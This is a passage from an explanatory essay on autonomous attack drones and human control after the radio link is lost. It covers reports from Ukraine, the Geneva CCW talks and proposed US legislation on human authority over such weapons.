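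This is a reasonable account of how people can control something they can't watch. The commander chooses a policy, much as Bratman's designer does, and accepts that it will sometimes give the wrong result. Schwarz and Renic object that programming a system in advance isn't the same as deciding to kill in the moment. Heller himself admits that nobody can know beforehand every target a weapon will attack.

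The objection is weak when the targets are tanks in an empty desert but strong when they are people in a town, where far more can change in an hour. Wesley and Poynton also want the strongest requirements for human review in populated areas and wherever a weapon selects people as targets. Their proposal includes keeping the ability to supervise and terminate the operation, which a commander loses when the radio link fails.

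### Losing the radio link

An operator who loses the link can no longer see the drone's video or order it to stop. The drone also stops receiving information from elsewhere, such as news of a ceasefire or a report that medics have moved into the building. Its own camera images may not show either.

| Weapon | New evidence after launch | What can stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | None that can affect it | Nothing |
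| Drone that an operator steers by video | Live video, and news from other people | The operator, until the last moments |
| Drone that locks on to a target the operator chose | The same until the link drops, then only its own sensors | The operator until the link drops, then only a programmed rule |
| Drone that picks its own target without a link | Only its own sensors | Only a programmed rule |

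The third row describes what has been common in Ukraine. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that both sides had used machine vision at scale only for the final stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. If the link drops a few seconds before impact, the operator's information is only a few seconds old. When a drone searches for targets alone, any information a human has about the scene is much older.

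Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that when jamming cuts the link during an attack, nobody may be able to verify afterwards what the drone detected or targeted. The liability of the people who launched it would then depend only on what they entered beforehand. An onboard recorder wouldn't fully solve this, because an attack drone usually destroys itself.

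Designers choose what a drone does when it loses the link to its operator. The US Air Force's Global Hawk, a large surveillance aircraft, lands itself at an emergency airfield, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. An attack drone could have a similar rule, but then an enemy could defeat it just by jamming the signal, and jamming is a large part of why armies want autonomy.

As a compromise, the drone's permission to attack without a link could expire, say, two minutes after its last contact, and the drone would then have to break off. At the crossroads in the earlier example, the chance that a civilian had arrived since the last contact would be at most 18% within that limit, compared with 95% after half an hour. The enemy could still stop an attack by jamming the drone for longer than two minutes, so a commander who set this limit would have to accept losing some attacks.

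### The reports from Ukraine

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told *New Scientist* that his drones had killed Russian soldiers in a 2024 trial with no human direction. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Gerald Mako, Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes ten drones that cut their communications near the town of Chasiv Yar, searched for targets and attacked. Castellanos-Jankiewicz puts the death toll at two or more.

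The evidence for this is thin. The claim comes from a man who makes such drones, and Mako wrote in August that Kyiv had not confirmed it. Ukraine officially says it doesn't field weapons that select and attack targets without people. Tom's Hardware also reports that Ukrainian drones killed soldiers autonomously in 2024. The report appears in a sentence about what the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told the *New York Times*, but it is unclear whether he was the source. Earlier claims were similarly weak. Heller named Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Punisher as autonomous weapons in use, but noted that people normally supervise both, so it was unclear whether either had ever attacked on its own.

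If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the drones had fresh sensing but very little else from the list above, with no video and no connection. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as telling the magazine that "Everything it sees will be killed". That description makes no exception for a soldier who surrenders. His company has not repeated the trial.

The evidence is better for an attack on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators found no antenna for contact with an operator, and air-defence officials detected no radio signals from any of the half-dozen drones in the group. The drone carried a camera and an Nvidia minicomputer that sells for a few hundred dollars. The Russians hadn't encrypted the computer, so experts could read the terrain images the drone navigated by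 and the code listing the kinds of object it should attack. They believe people chose the petrol station and left the software to pick a final target there, such as a propane tank.

Nearly all of this comes from officials of a country at war with Russia. The *New York Times* reporters photographed minicomputers in the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Still, a missing antenna and radio silence are physical evidence, which is much harder to explain away than a manufacturer's claims about its product.

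According to Tom's Hardware, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The deaths are therefore a poor example of software choosing the wrong target. Checking the propane tanks a second time would not have prevented them, but better obstacle avoidance or an operator watching the video might have.

A petrol station is a civilian object unless it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The reports don't indicate that anyone had established that this one met both conditions. If nobody had, the attack was already unlawful at the planning stage, and the duty to reconsider it would have come too late to be the main safeguard.

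### The Geneva talks and the bills in Congress

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the convention makes decisions by consensus.

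The members agreed instead that a group of experts would spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether to make it binding. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement" and that the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. In December the ICRC called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law blog.

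A binding treaty might not have dealt with lost links. The experts' latest draft covered human control before and during deployment, but Castellanos-Jankiewicz complained three days before the conference that the draft still left a gap for weapons operating where nobody can observe them.

US senators introduced two bills in June, one on the design and safety of autonomous weapons and one on human judgment in their use. The Senate's draft defence authorisation bill would also forbid lethal force by these weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

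The bill that comes closest to the question of calling off an attack is H.R. 9729, which U.S. Congress' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026) records as introduced in the House on 16 July and sent to the Armed Services Committee. Under the text of the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, the Secretary of Defense would have to set up procedures to:

- identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating any use of force that involves an autonomous or AI-enabled system
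- make sure that a person oversees, approves or takes part in each decision to kill intentionally with such a system
- for the first five years, have a commander or operator check each target against a second source, or data that AI did not exclusively generate.

The first item mentions terminating force, but nothing in the bill says a weapon must be able to receive an order to stop. A court or the Pentagon might infer that requirement, since it arguably makes little sense to name someone responsible for terminating an attack by a drone with no antenna. The second item, however, concerns the decision to use the system, which a commander could make before launch.

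Requiring a second source is a good idea, given that Petrov waited for ground radar and the Patriot crews had almost nothing to check their screens against. But the bill sets no time limit for the check. A satellite photograph from the previous day might satisfy it, but would not show a change in the last ten minutes. The bill also exempts missile defence and other systems that intercept incoming weapons, so the check would not have applied to the Patriot batteries.

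Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to report how far the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to report how many of those attacks would have been mistakes. Without that number, Congress couldn't weigh the mistakes avoided against the disruption to legitimate attacks.
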